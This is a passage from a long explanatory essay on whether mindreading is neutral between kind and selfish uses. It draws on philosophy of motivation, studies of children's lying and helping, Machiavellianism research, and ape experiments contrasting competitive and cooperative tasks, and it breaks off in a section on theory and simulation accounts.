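The claim that mindreading produces beliefs is close to a definition, and researchers treat it as one in the standard tests. In a false-belief test, a child watches one person put a toy somewhere and leave, then watches another person move it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. A child who answers correctly has a belief about the first person's belief, but may not care whether the toy is found.

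Skill at mindreading also seems to be largely separate from sympathy. *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) cites studies that followed children over time and found at best weak links between mindreading and empathy. In *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?* (Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues, 2013), 107 French adults looked at photographs of people's eyes and picked the word that best described what each person was thinking or feeling. Their scores had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how strongly they said they shared other people's emotions. This may be partly because the researchers measured mindreading with a test and emotion sharing with a questionnaire.

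The premise is weakest when someone is reading a feeling. If Ben understands Ana's distress partly by becoming distressed himself, he gets both a belief about her and an unpleasant feeling that he wants to stop. Researchers disagree about how much understanding depends on sharing feelings in this way, and people with psychopathy are an important test case. But working out where Ana thinks the cake is doesn't seem to give Ben any such feeling.

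### Whether a belief can motivate

The idea that beliefs set no goals comes from the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that reason is the slave of the passions. On his view, people can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. Philosophers now often explain this by direction of fit. According to *desire and motivation* on PhilPapers, beliefs function to represent the world accurately, while desires function to make the world fit them. Suppose there is no milk in Ben's fridge. If he believes there is some, he should change his belief, but if he wants some there, he goes to the shop.

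The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of someone who believes an antibiotic will cure a certain infection. She may take it if she thinks she has the infection and either wants to be cured or judges that she ought to treat it. Otherwise the belief does not move her. Sinhababu's *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008) defends a strong version of Hume's view, in which an action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. In this view, reasoning can change what people desire only if it starts from something they already desire.

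In the kitchen, Ben's belief that Ana is looking in the wrong place does not lead him to act until he also wants something. As PhilPapers also notes, people's ultimate desires may be for the welfare of others, so Hume's view does not imply that everyone is selfish.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel challenged this view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He distinguished desires that simply arise, such as hunger, from motivated desires, which people reach by thinking. He accepted that anyone who acts for an end can be said to want it. But he held that this may be only another way of saying that a consideration moved them, and that the desire need not have helped to cause the action. Philippa Foot, who accepted Nagel's argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He wants to avoid hunger in the sense that he is shopping for that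 reason. On Nagel's account, his belief that he would otherwise be hungry could have been enough to make him go.

Nagel thought that other people's interests could move someone in the same way. According to Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel*, he found the alternative intolerable. If beliefs needed the help of desires to motivate action, one person's pain would give another a reason to act only if the other happened to care about it, and a callous person might be making no mistake. If Nagel is right, the premise that beliefs set no goals fails in just the cases where mindreading matters most, because recognising that Ana has a reason to want help could itself lead Ben to help her.

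Pigden replies that Nagel has refuted only one rather silly argument for Hume's view, which infers from the way people talk that there is a desire behind every action. It does not follow that the desire is absent or has no effect. Having sunburn implies that the sun burned you, but the sun is still a real cause. Pigden also imagines a rational mantis from Mars that enjoys eating human brains, knows that eating Pigden's would be wrong, and has no wish to do right. Nagel's followers can insist that such a creature would not be fully rational, but Pigden thinks they would then win the argument only by how they define "rational".

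This dispute matters less to the exaptation argument than one might expect. Nagel's thesis is about what moves people insofar as they are rational, so it allows that Ben could see that Ana needs help and do nothing. Nagel would call that a failure of reason. A motive that came from reason alone would also affect any rational mindreader, whether its ancestors had been rivals or partners. Nagel therefore gives us grounds to doubt that mindreading is neutral between helping and harming, but no grounds to attribute the difference to evolution.

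### Motives and the reasons they evolved

If beliefs depend on goals for their direction, it matters where the goals come from. In *With a Little Help from a Friend*, de Waal (2007) asks what animals want when they help. He describes Peony, an old captive chimpanzee with bad arthritis, who was struggling to climb up to a grooming group when a younger, unrelated female pushed her up from behind. Biologists explain helping by its benefits to the helper's relatives, or to the helper when the help is later returned. Many people conclude that animals cooperate for selfish reasons, but de Waal objects that any return usually comes so much later that the animal could hardly connect it with what it did.

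De Waal compares helping with sex to illustrate motivational autonomy, the idea that an animal's motive for a behavior can be independent of why the behavior evolved. Sex evolved because it leads to offspring. As far as anyone knows, other animals are unaware of this, so they cannot be mating in order to have young. Humans know, but much of the time they have sex for other reasons. A mismatch between motive and evolutionary benefit can also make an animal look kinder than it is. A honeybee that stings an intruder dies defending the hive, and biologists call this altruism because it harms her and benefits others. But her motive, as de Waal (2008) points out in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, is more likely aggression than kindness.

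The psychologist Gordon Allport had used a similar phrase for a change within a single life. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living, later become a wealthy banker, and still long for the sea. A miser who learned thrift in poverty keeps hoarding after the need has passed. Allport wrote that any remaining bond with the original motive is "historical, not functional".

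He also cited an experiment in which a researcher put collodion, a sticky solution, on rats' ears. A month later, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than normal. The human examples are harder to assess because an old habit may continue because of a new reward that nobody has noticed. For example, the banker might miss his shipmates more than the sea.

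Allport and de Waal describe different kinds of independence. Allport's sailor once wanted wages, but a love of the sea replaced that motive. De Waal writes that a motive "becomes disconnected" from its evolutionary goal, but an animal that has never known where offspring come from never aimed to produce them. Evolution can favour a behaviour for one reason and give the animal a different motive for it from the start.

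This supports the exaptation argument up to a point. Even if mindreading spread because it helped our ancestors beat their rivals, people who read minds need not want to beat anyone, just as couples who have sex need not want children.

De Waal still thinks that evolution limits what animals want. On his account, natural selection favoured psychological mechanisms that make animals help spontaneously, because over many generations the benefits of helping outweighed the costs. Individual animals therefore do not have to weigh them. Sex works in the same way. Animals may have no wish for offspring, but they have a strong wish to mate. This motive differs from the evolutionary reason for mating, but selection favoured it because it usually led to offspring.

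De Waal traces empathy to parental care. Birds and mammals that responded to their young left more descendants than those that ignored them. Once animals had this capacity, they could apply it to other companions. Male macaques hurt while trying to join a new group often return temporarily to their old one, where others are more likely to lick their wounds clean. De Waal adds that empathy must still be advantageous on average and in the long run, however independent the motive is. An inherited wish to help everyone equally, no matter what the helper loses, would probably not last.

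Motivational autonomy can also support the origin-bias claim. Natural selection may have given mindreaders desires to help or to win that are not calculations of advantage but still affect how they use mindreading. De Waal's reasoning does not settle whether these motives evolved together with mindreading or separately. If they evolved separately, mindreading could serve whichever motive was active at the time, and its own origin would make little difference to how it is used.

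### Access to goals

The remaining premise is that beliefs about others can serve any goal. Ordinary beliefs seem to work this way. Someone who learns that a bridge has closed can use the information to choose another route to work, warn a friend or trap an enemy on the wrong bank. It would be odd if beliefs about minds were an exception, and Ben's four options in the kitchen suggest that they are not.

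This argument assumes that the agent has already formed a belief about another's mental state. But an agent may form such beliefs only in certain situations. Some researchers think apes, for example, form them only when competing for food. If mindreading is limited in this way, it could serve other goals in principle but would seldom do so in practice.

Allport's paper suggests that a skill can change what its owner wants, which further complicates the argument. He noted that people tend to like doing what they do well, and that a skill learned for an outside reason often becomes an interest in its own right. A student may take a subject because the class meets at a convenient hour and then devote a lifetime to it. Similarly, a poker player who learns to read opponents for money might come to enjoy outguessing people, and a nurse who learns to read patients might come to enjoy putting them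 at ease. In both cases, practice would have tied the capacity to a particular motive. If a skill evolved in competition and people mostly practised it in competition, they could each develop a competitive motive for using it even if they inherited none.

### Children who help and children who lie

If mindreading can serve both kind and selfish goals, we would expect children who are better at it to act in both ways more often. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, support this. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) found that children who were better at mindreading tended to help, cooperate and comfort more. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) found that they also tended to lie more.

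| | Imuta, Henry and colleagues | Lee and Imuta |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Helping, cooperating, comforting | Lying |
| Studies | 76 | 81 |
| Children | 6,432 | 7,826 |
| Ages | 2 to 12 | 2 to 14 |
| Correlation with mindreading (*r*) | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Shared variance (*r*²) | about 4% | about 5% |

Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of variation in one measure that is linearly related to variation in the other. Here 0.19² is 0.036 and 0.23² is 0.053, so about 95 per cent of the variation in either helpfulness or lying has no linear relation to mindreading scores. Comparing two children picked at random also shows how small the effects are. If the scores follow bell curves, the better mindreader will also be the more helpful child about 56 times in 100, and the bigger liar about 57 times, compared with 50 by chance.

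The link with helpful behaviour was slightly stronger in children aged six and older. Among the parts of lying, mindreading was most strongly linked to keeping up a lie after telling it and most weakly linked to lying spontaneously. We would expect this if mindreading contributes more to how well children lie than to whether they want to. Another meta-analysis, *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021), found a lower correlation between mindreading and lying, 0.17.

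The correlations of 0.23 and 0.19 don't show that mindreading favours lying. The studies measured the behaviours with different tasks, and some lies are kind. More basically, a correlation describes differences between children, not how often any child does something. If every child used mindreading to help twenty times a day and to deceive once a week, the two correlations could still be the same.

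The correlations also don't show that mindreading causes either behaviour. Older or more fluent children may do better at mindreading tests and also lie more skilfully, and telling lies may teach children about minds. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Children who better understood that people want different things and can lack knowledge went on to lie more. Understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. Lying predicted later progress in understanding how beliefs affect emotions.

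### Training children to read minds

An experiment can provide better evidence of cause. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) had three-year-olds in China play a hiding game. The child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter closed her eyes. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked under whichever cup the child indicated. If she found the sweet, she kept it, so the child could win only by lying. The researchers had promised each child a favourite sticker for winning ten sweets, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*.

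The researchers selected 42 children who had told the truth in all ten rounds, losing every time, and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of training. Each group had six sessions, one every other day. One group learned about beliefs. For example, they guessed that a pencil box held pencils, discovered that it did not, and then considered what someone who had not looked inside would think. The other group practised tasks unrelated to minds.

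When the children played the hiding game again, those who had learned about beliefs lied in about six out of ten rounds, while the others lied in fewer than two, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reports in *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (South Carolina Public Radio, 2015). The difference lasted more than a month.

This is good evidence for the exaptation argument. The children were already dismayed at losing their sweets, and nothing in the pencil-box exercise encourages anyone to lie. They seem to have had the goal all along and to have used a new ability to pursue it. The result fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that understanding false beliefs did not predict lying, but the training may also have taught something simpler that would be enough to fool the experimenter, such as that people do not know what they have not seen. The experiment cannot show that mindreading leads to deceit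 more readily than to kindness, because lying was the only use for it that the game rewarded.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, tried something similar with kind lies. A research assistant gave nine- and ten-year-olds a present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper, and said she had chosen it herself. She then asked how they liked it. The researchers kept only children who admitted disliking it, and 66 completed the study. About half attended four weekly classes discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffing and jokes. The rest discussed stories about physical events.

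Two weeks after the classes ended, the children received another bad present. The researchers gave one point for claiming to like it and another for backing up the claim plausibly. The group that had studied minds averaged 0.81 points, and the other group averaged 0.21. Six months later the advantage was gone, with averages of 0.38 and 0.44.

The researchers had left out a story about a white lie so as not to give the children a model for the test. But one of the persuasion stories was about a girl who gets a friend off a swing by pretending that the friend's mother wants her at home. The children had thus discussed selfish deceit before some of them told polite lies. They may have learned how beliefs work and applied this to a different goal, as the exaptation argument predicts, or they may have learned only that people often get away with lying. The polite lies also may not have been kind,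 since a child might praise a garbage bag to escape an awkward conversation.

The two experiments differed in participants' ages and the kind of training, so we cannot compare the sizes of their effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, came closer to a fair comparison by changing the hiding game so that a lie won something for another person. Among 109 children aged three to five, the older ones told more of these lies, and those who understood false beliefs better also tended to do so. The study included no training, so this is another correlation, but it suggests that children can deceive in much the same way for someone else's benefit as for their own.

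### Machiavellian adults

Psychologists also use "Machiavellian" for a personality trait, which is separate from the hypothesis about how social intelligence evolved. They usually measure the trait by asking people how far they agree with twenty statements about deceiving others, human nature and morality. High scorers tend to manipulate other people and be cynical about them. We might expect them to be good mindreaders, since they would have more use for the skill.

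Al Aïn and colleagues cite conflicting studies, which found Machiavellian adults to be better than others at mindreading, worse, or no different. In their own French sample, more Machiavellian people tended to do worse on the eyes test (*r* = −0.25) and to report less empathy (*r* = −0.40). Lower eyes-test scores were associated mainly with a cynical view of human nature (*r* = −0.30). Their correlation with approval of deceit was weak (*r* = −0.12) and could be due to chance in a sample of that size.

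Part of the confusion may come from combining different traits in one score. *Re-conceptualizing Machiavellianism and Social-Cognitive Skills* measured these traits separately in 461 college students. Students who scored high on planning were better at judging individuals and at predicting how people in general behave. Those who scored high on antagonism were worse at both. Cynicism generally made no difference, which does not match the French result. If planning goes with better judgment and antagonism with worse, the overall correlation will depend on how much of each trait a questionnaire measures.

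The exaptation argument requires only that people who wish to manipulate others can still read minds, not that they are especially good at it. Even with a correlation of −0.25, about 42 per cent of people who are above average in Machiavellianism will also be above average on the eyes test, if the scores follow bell curves. The mixed results are more of a problem for anyone who thinks that mindreading is still mainly for manipulation, because on that view we would expect manipulators to be clearly better at it.

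### Able to serve any goal, or equally likely to

Suppose Ben notices forty times in a month that somebody lacks information he has. He shares it on thirty-five of those occasions, keeps quiet on four and misleads the person on one. He can use mindreading to help or to deceive, and the conclusion of the exaptation argument is true of him. But he is thirty-five times as likely to inform someone as to mislead them.

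The argument shows only that mindreading can serve any goal. To show that it is equally likely to serve any goal, we would also have to assume that every kind of goal prompts people to read minds equally readily, and that mindreaders have no lasting preference for some goals over others. Neither assumption follows from the premises, and the origin-bias claim is that at least one of them is false. A defender of that claim can therefore accept the whole exaptation argument. The training experiments do not count against the claim either, because they show what children can do when a situation rewards it.

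Studies of bullying bear more directly on the question of likelihood, because they look at what children do among themselves. Imuta, Song and colleagues combined 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents and found no relation between mindreading and bullying, although some researchers had assumed that bullies misunderstand other people and others later suggested that they are skilled manipulators. Bullies tended to have less empathy. Children who defended victims tended to be better at mindreading and to have more empathy, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.32.

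Mindreading therefore correlates more strongly with defending than with bullying, as we would expect if children used it more readily to protect than to harm. But defending someone may take more understanding than hitting someone does. Parents and teachers also praise children who stand up for others and punish those who bully, so even a real preference for protecting people could come from upbringing, whatever mindreading evolved for.

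## Whether apes read minds better in competition than in cooperation

The exaptation argument assumes that an agent can use its beliefs about other minds to pursue any of its goals. Chimpanzees have long looked like an exception, because in laboratory experiments they seemed to grasp what others see and know when competing for food, but not when somebody was trying to help them find it.

Most of the failures come from the object-choice task. An experimenter hides food in one of two containers, out of the ape's sight, then points to the right one, and the ape may open only one. Human infants begin to succeed at around 14 months. Apes usually guess, although they want the food and readily follow a pointing hand or a gaze to other things. Chimpanzees also did badly when they could beg from either of two people. They preferred someone facing them to someone with her back turned, but begged just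 as readily from a person with a bucket over his head as from one who could see them.

Field reports were more encouraging. *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) repeats Jane Goodall's account of a chimpanzee that spotted fruit in a tree and avoided looking at it until the others had left. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.) Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) explain that almost all the laboratory failures involved cooperative communication with humans, whereas many of the promising field reports involved competition with other chimpanzees. This contrast led researchers to try competitive experiments in the laboratory.

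### Competing for hidden food

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) had a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for food. The two waited in rooms on opposite sides of a middle room. Each could look under a partly raised door while a person put down two pieces of food there, and each could see the other looking. In the crucial trials, one piece lay in the open and the other lay behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Dominants took nearly all the food they could see and reach, so the subordinate's best chance was the hidden piece. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the visible one.

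A subordinate could have done this by watching which way the dominant went. The researchers therefore gave subordinates a small head start, and on some trials they kept the dominant's door closed so that there was no movement to watch.

The 2001 experiments by Hare and colleagues tested whether subordinates also kept track of what a rival had seen earlier. The researchers formed 33 pairs from twelve chimpanzees and put one piece of fruit behind one of two cloth barriers, always on the subordinate's side. The dominant either watched the hiding, missed it because her door was shut, or watched it but missed the experimenters moving the fruit behind the other barrier. The fruit was out of her sight by the time the contest began, so the conditions differed only in what she had seen before.

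Subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed about where it was. In each comparison, this was true of all eight subordinates whose success differed between conditions. This alone is weak evidence of mind reading, because a rival who does not know where the fruit is will find less of it whatever the subordinate understands. Subordinates also held back from approaching more often when the dominant knew where the fruit was, which is better evidence. This difference was clear in the comparison with uninformed rivals. In the comparison with misinformed rivals, six of seven subordinates showed it, which could still be chance.

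When the researchers replaced a dominant that had watched the food being hidden with one that had not, the subordinates adjusted to the newcomer. But when there were two hidden pieces and the dominant had seen only one of them being hidden, subordinates did not consistently choose the other. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the contest. *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, by Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, reports that the layout of the space affects whether subordinates prefer food that a rival cannot see, possibly because it changes how intense the competition is. So even in competition, chimpanzees only sometimes act on what a rival can see or has seen.

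These contests also differed from the pointing experiments in almost every respect. The apes faced other chimpanzees rather than people, and they could see for themselves where the food was. To find out whether competition itself improved the apes' performance, researchers had to give them the same task with a helper and with a rival.

### A helper and a rival

In *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, Hare and Tomasello (2004) ran four experiments using cooperative and competitive versions of two tasks, the object-choice task and one in which chimpanzees had to pick the right option by its location. In the cooperative version of the object-choice task, a helpful person pointed to the container with the food and looked back and forth between it and the chimpanzee. In the competitive version, a competitor tried to get the food for himself, reaching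 towards the container without success. The chimpanzees did no better than chance when they saw the pointing but found the food when they saw the reaching, although the arm was in much the same position. They also did better when competing in the location task, and there was some evidence that competing against another chimpanzee helped them most.

Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, offer an explanation. When a person strains to reach a bucket, she evidently wants what is in it, so it probably contains something good. If she points to the bucket instead, she shows no goal of her own, and the ape has to understand that she is trying to help by telling it where to look.

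Herrmann and Tomasello then compared two gestures, both addressed to the ape. Ten chimpanzees and two bonobos each met one experimenter who let them take food and another who pulled it away. After hiding a piece of banana, the helpful one pointed to the right container and told the ape to look. The other held out her palm towards the right container, firmly told the ape not to take that one, and turned her back. The apes found the banana in 56 per cent of trials after the pointing and 69 per cent after the prohibition, where guessing would give 50. Nine of the twelve did better with the prohibition. But two chimpanzees, Sandra and Frodo, each followed the helpful pointing in nine trials out of ten, which would happen by guessing about once in a hundred times.

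In a similar test, children also did better with the prohibition at 18 months, but at 24 months they did better with the pointing. This may be because a helpful point is harder to interpret than a prohibition, which seems more likely than human mindreading being for competition at 18 months and for cooperation half a year later. A helpful point could be harder for apes to interpret too.

### The competitive cognition hypothesis and its rivals

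*Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues, 2017) discusses the competitive cognition hypothesis, which holds that chimpanzees generally show more social skill when competing than when cooperating because their social lives are competitive. Chimpanzees compete for food that one animal can keep to itself, and primates rarely tell each other where such food is. Selection would then have acted much more often on their ability to read rivals than on their ability to read animals trying to inform them.

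On a stronger version of the claim, chimpanzees can use mindreading only in competition. If so, the exaptation argument's premise about access to goals is false for chimpanzees. On the weaker version, chimpanzees can also use their beliefs about others for cooperative goals, but do so less often.

Both versions attribute the difference to evolution, but experience could also explain it. Hare, Call and Tomasello suggested that a human's helpful pointing conflicts with both the pressures under which chimpanzees evolved and their own experience with food. A chimpanzee that has spent its life losing food to others could learn to watch rivals closely without inheriting any bias to do so.

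Unfamiliar signals could also explain much of the difference, since chimpanzees are not known to point out hidden food to one another. They have also failed to fetch an object when a person pointed to it because she wanted it for herself, which suggests that pointing can confuse them even when they do not have to understand a generous motive.

Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, think that chimpanzees often fail to follow pointing because they are not paying attention to the person. Nine chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary each had a key that would open one of two boxes. One box held tools that the ape and a human partner needed to get grapes out of a third box. The apes chose correctly in 53 per cent of trials when the experimenter pointed in silence, and in 73 per cent when the experimenter also called the ape's name and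 imitated chimpanzee food grunts. When the experimenter grunted and looked at the box with the tools but did not point, the apes chose correctly in only 46 per cent of trials, so the grunts alone did not guide them to it.

This is good evidence that chimpanzees can use a pointing gesture meant to help them. It is less clear that inattention was the whole problem in earlier experiments, because Herrmann and Tomasello's helpful experimenter had also called each ape by name. Melis and colleagues suspect that chimpanzees need several attention-grabbing cues together. They also keep part of the competitive hypothesis, suggesting that foraging chimpanzees pay little attention to others except potential competitors.

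Low tolerance over food can explain some of apes' failures to cooperate with each other. In many pairs of chimpanzees, the dominant takes all the food, so the subordinate gains nothing by cooperating, even if it understands what the dominant knows. Pairs that can feed side by side do cooperate to pull in a tray of food. But low tolerance between apes cannot explain why chimpanzees ignore a person who points to food and lets them eat it.

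Apes may also lack the motivation to cooperate. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment* (2024), chimpanzees could tilt a seesaw to redirect food. The same action could either let a dominant groupmate eat too or keep the food out of its reach, and overall the chimpanzees used it to deny access. Apes with that preference could look like poor mindreaders in any experiment where success depends on wanting to share.

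### One gesture with two meanings

The cooperative and competitive versions of a task can differ in ways unrelated to anyone's motive. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* gives an example from Hare and Tomasello's experiments. In the competitive version, a chimpanzee had to open a transparent panel before it could choose a container. A wrong choice therefore wasted more effort, which may have led the apes to watch the experimenter more carefully.

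MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, avoided such differences by using the same gesture for both purposes. They tested 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos at African sanctuaries. The experimenter put a piece of banana on each side of a table, in plain view, and pointed to one. He had earlier shared food with half the apes, and they got a piece only if they took the one he pointed to. He had pulled food away from the other half, and they had to take the piece he didn't point to. Apes chose correctly in 69 per cent of trials with the helpful experimenter and 42 per cent with the competitive one, the reverse of what MacLean and Hare had predicted.

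This does not show that apes understand helpers better. An ape that simply took the food nearest the hand would always be right with the helper and always wrong with the competitor. It is more informative to compare how often the apes took the piece he pointed to, in this experiment and in two others with less obvious gestures:

| Gesture | Helpful experimenter | Competitive experimenter |
|---|---|---|
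| Hand about 5 cm from the food | 69% | 58% |
| Finger about 25 cm from the food | 57% | 54% |
| Finger held in front of the chest | 49% | 53% |

The apes seem to have responded mainly to where the hand was. Its position made a difference of 20 percentage points with the helpful experimenter, while the experimenter's motive made a difference of at most 11.

Apes being drawn to the hand cannot explain Herrmann and Tomasello's result, because both gestures indicated the right container and such an ape would have succeeded either way. But the two experimenters also differed in tone of voice, hand shape and where they looked, so the apes might have reacted to any of these.

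MacLean and Hare also found that a brief acquaintance with an experimenter could affect apes' later performance. About a week after the first experiment, the same experimenter helpfully pointed to hidden food for all 40 apes. In the first ten trials, apes who had known him as a helper chose correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who had known him as a competitor. The difference was no longer significant in the next ten trials. If a few minutes with a competitor can have an effect a week later, years of competition in a captive group could have a much larger one.

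### Letting a partner see

Grueneisen and colleagues designed a game in which considering another ape's view was useful in both cooperation and competition. One ape chose a part of an apparatus, and then a second ape chose. A barrier hid some of the apparatus from the second ape. In the cooperative game, both got food if they chose the same part, so the first ape should choose where its partner could see. In the competitive game, the second ape still tried to match the first ape's choice, but the first got food only if their choices differed, so it should choose behind the barrier.

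Twelve chimpanzees and bonobos played each game 24 times. The correct choice was to act in view of the other ape when cooperating and out of its view when competing. They chose correctly in 68 per cent of cooperative trials but only 44 per cent of competitive ones, which means they acted in view in 56 per cent of competitive trials. In a separate test with a passive partner, apes had no general preference for acting in view. Four-year-old children who played similar games with a puppet did better when competing, choosing correctly in 71 per cent of competitive trials and 53 per cent of cooperative ones.

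Someone who thinks ape mindreading evolved for competition and human mindreading for cooperation would have expected the opposite in both cases. Grueneisen and colleagues do not conclude that apes are better at cooperating, because apes have been skilful against rivals in other experiments, and these apes may have understood the cooperative game better. The children's choices may be misleading too, because when an experimenter later asked where it had been easier to win, children from the cooperative game answered more accurately than those from the competitive one.

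The apes chose to make their actions more visible to a partner who needed to see them. This is still evidence against the claim that they can use mindreading only in competition.

To cooperate in this game, each ape only had to assume that the other wanted food, as in competition. Neither had to be kind or understand kindness. Grueneisen and colleagues suggest that the apes may have treated their partners as social tools for getting food. If so, the important difference may be between others who want something for themselves and others who want to inform, rather than between rivals and partners.

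Chimpanzees come closer to informing others when they warn about snakes. In 2012, Catherine Crockford and colleagues reported that wild chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a nearby snake when their groupmates did not know about it than when they did. The callers were not trying to get food, and the information was useful to the others. But as Townrow and Krupenye note, the callers might have been more agitated in some situations, or responding to how their groupmates behaved.

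*Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* found that chimpanzees were better than bonobos at informing others of a threat. The proposed explanation is that chimpanzees are more motivated to warn their companions, not that they understand more. Competition between neighbouring groups may have helped produce this motivation, because territorial animals depend on their own group. If so, an evolutionary history of competition could have made chimpanzees more cooperative with some of their companions.

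### Bonobos with an ignorant partner

Townrow and Krupenye designed their bonobo experiment to rule out fear and the partner's behaviour as explanations. They tested three males, Nyota (aged 25), Kanzi (43) and Teco (13). Each watched an assistant hide food under one of three cups while his human partner sat across the table behind a barrier, which was either solid or had a window the partner could watch through. The assistant then removed the barrier, and for ten seconds the partner looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. He did this whether or not he knew, so his behaviour didn't reveal whether he had seen the food being hidden.

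Each bonobo had 24 trials with a partner who had seen the food being hidden and 24 with one who had not. These were mixed with 72 practice trials in which the partner watched and then uncovered the food immediately.

The bonobos pointed more often and sooner for an ignorant partner than for a knowledgeable one. The odds of pointing for a knowledgeable partner were 0.29 times the odds for an ignorant one. For example, a bonobo that pointed for an ignorant partner in 80 per cent of trials would point for a knowledgeable one in about 54 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.67. When the bonobos pointed, they chose the right cup more often than chance. In a further test, Nyota pointed more when an ignorant partner was present than when nobody was, so he was not merely reaching for the food.

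The bonobos were getting food for themselves, so the experiment shows coordination but not generosity. It is also hard to generalise from three males, especially as Kanzi had communicated with people through symbols for decades, and apes with long experience of humans tend to do better in pointing tasks.

Tauzin bases the objection about learned rewards on the practice trials, in which food arrived without pointing. The trials with a window were almost the same as the practice trials, so the bonobos may have continued not to point. When the barrier was solid and they did not point, the partner had to guess and they got food only a third of the time, which could have taught them that pointing helped them get food. They might also have already had a habit of pointing at food, which the practice trials suppressed only when the partner could watch. In earlier experiments without such practice,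 Tauzin and colleagues found that apes could adjust their pointing, but only human infants used it to give an ignorant partner more relevant information.

Townrow and Krupenye had already reported no evidence of learning during the test. This counts against the suggestion that the solid barrier taught the bonobos to point, although a small effect would be easy to miss with three apes. It is weaker evidence against a habit formed before the test, which could have affected their behaviour from the first trial. Townrow and Krupenye think the bonobos considered what the partner knew because they had learned that an informed partner would help them. In most object-choice experiments, the person already knows where the food is, and an ape only has to point clearly.

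Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that bonobos can flexibly influence what others do, but doubt that bonobos understand ignorance. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key outside the window. If a stranger walked past, the prisoner would bang on the window and point to the key without any idea of what the stranger knew. Similarly, a bonobo may recognise that a partner who saw the food being hidden knows where it is, but have no view about the mind of a partner who did not see it. Royka and Santos would be more convinced if bonobos expected an ignorant person to look for information, or were surprised if that person found food on the first try among 50 possible places.

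In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) concede that their experiment alone cannot rule out this interpretation, and they welcome the proposed tests. They still prefer their own interpretation because other studies have found that apes can track what others believe, including one study in which the apes were helping a person.

Tauzin's objection is the more serious one for whether apes can use mindreading cooperatively, because if it is correct, the bonobos may have learned only when pointing was worth the effort. Even if Royka and Santos are right, the bonobos still kept track of whether their partner knew where the food was and used this to decide when to point.

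### Limits, triggers and motives

Apes still have some difficulties with mindreading when they are competing. *A competitive nonverbal false belief task for children and apes* (Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which a human competitor watched an experimenter hide a reward in one of two containers. The experimenter switched the containers while the competitor was out of the room or had turned around, and the competitor then reached for the wrong one. Five-year-olds worked out that the reward was in the other container, but chimpanzees and bonobos did not. When the competitor had left the room, however, the apes looked at the other container more often than they did when the competitor's belief was true, so they may have had some uncertain understanding.

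Apes can fail to use a rival's false belief and still use what a partner can see, so the limits of their mindreading do not match the division between competition and cooperation. This is evidence against the view that their mindreading is restricted to competition, and it supports the exaptation argument's premise that beliefs about others can be used for cooperative goals.

The results better support a constraint on what triggers mindreading. Chimpanzees seem to respond more readily to someone who visibly wants the food than to someone who is only offering information, unless the informant makes a special effort to get their attention. But the trigger is not strictly competition, because a partner who wants food can also prompt mindreading. The trigger may also be learned, which could be tested by comparing apes that grew up with different amounts of competition over food. Melis and colleagues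 cite a study of 138 chimpanzees in which upbringing did not affect how well they followed an experimenter's pointing, but the experimenter's finger was right next to the container, so the chimpanzees may not have needed mindreading to succeed.

The seesaw experiment suggests that chimpanzees often prefer to keep food from a groupmate. They could have this preference without considering what the groupmate sees or knows, so the experiment does not show that the preference evolved with mindreading or that mindreading triggers it.

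## Whether understanding another's feelings brings concern for them

The apes in these experiments had to work out what a rival or partner knew or could see, which they could do without feeling anything for them. Recognising a feeling may be different, because an observer who shares someone's pain not only believes that the person is in pain but also has a motive to help. Mindreading might then favour helping over hurting, at least where pain is involved.

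### Theory and simulation

Whether understanding another's feelings brings concern for them depends partly on how people read minds, and there are two main accounts of this. Suppose Ben sees Ana burn her hand on a baking tray. According to the theory account, Ben infers what she feels from general facts about minds, for example that burns hurt and that people in pain want it to stop. He can do this without ever having burned himself, just as a doctor can know that kidney stones are agonising without having had them.

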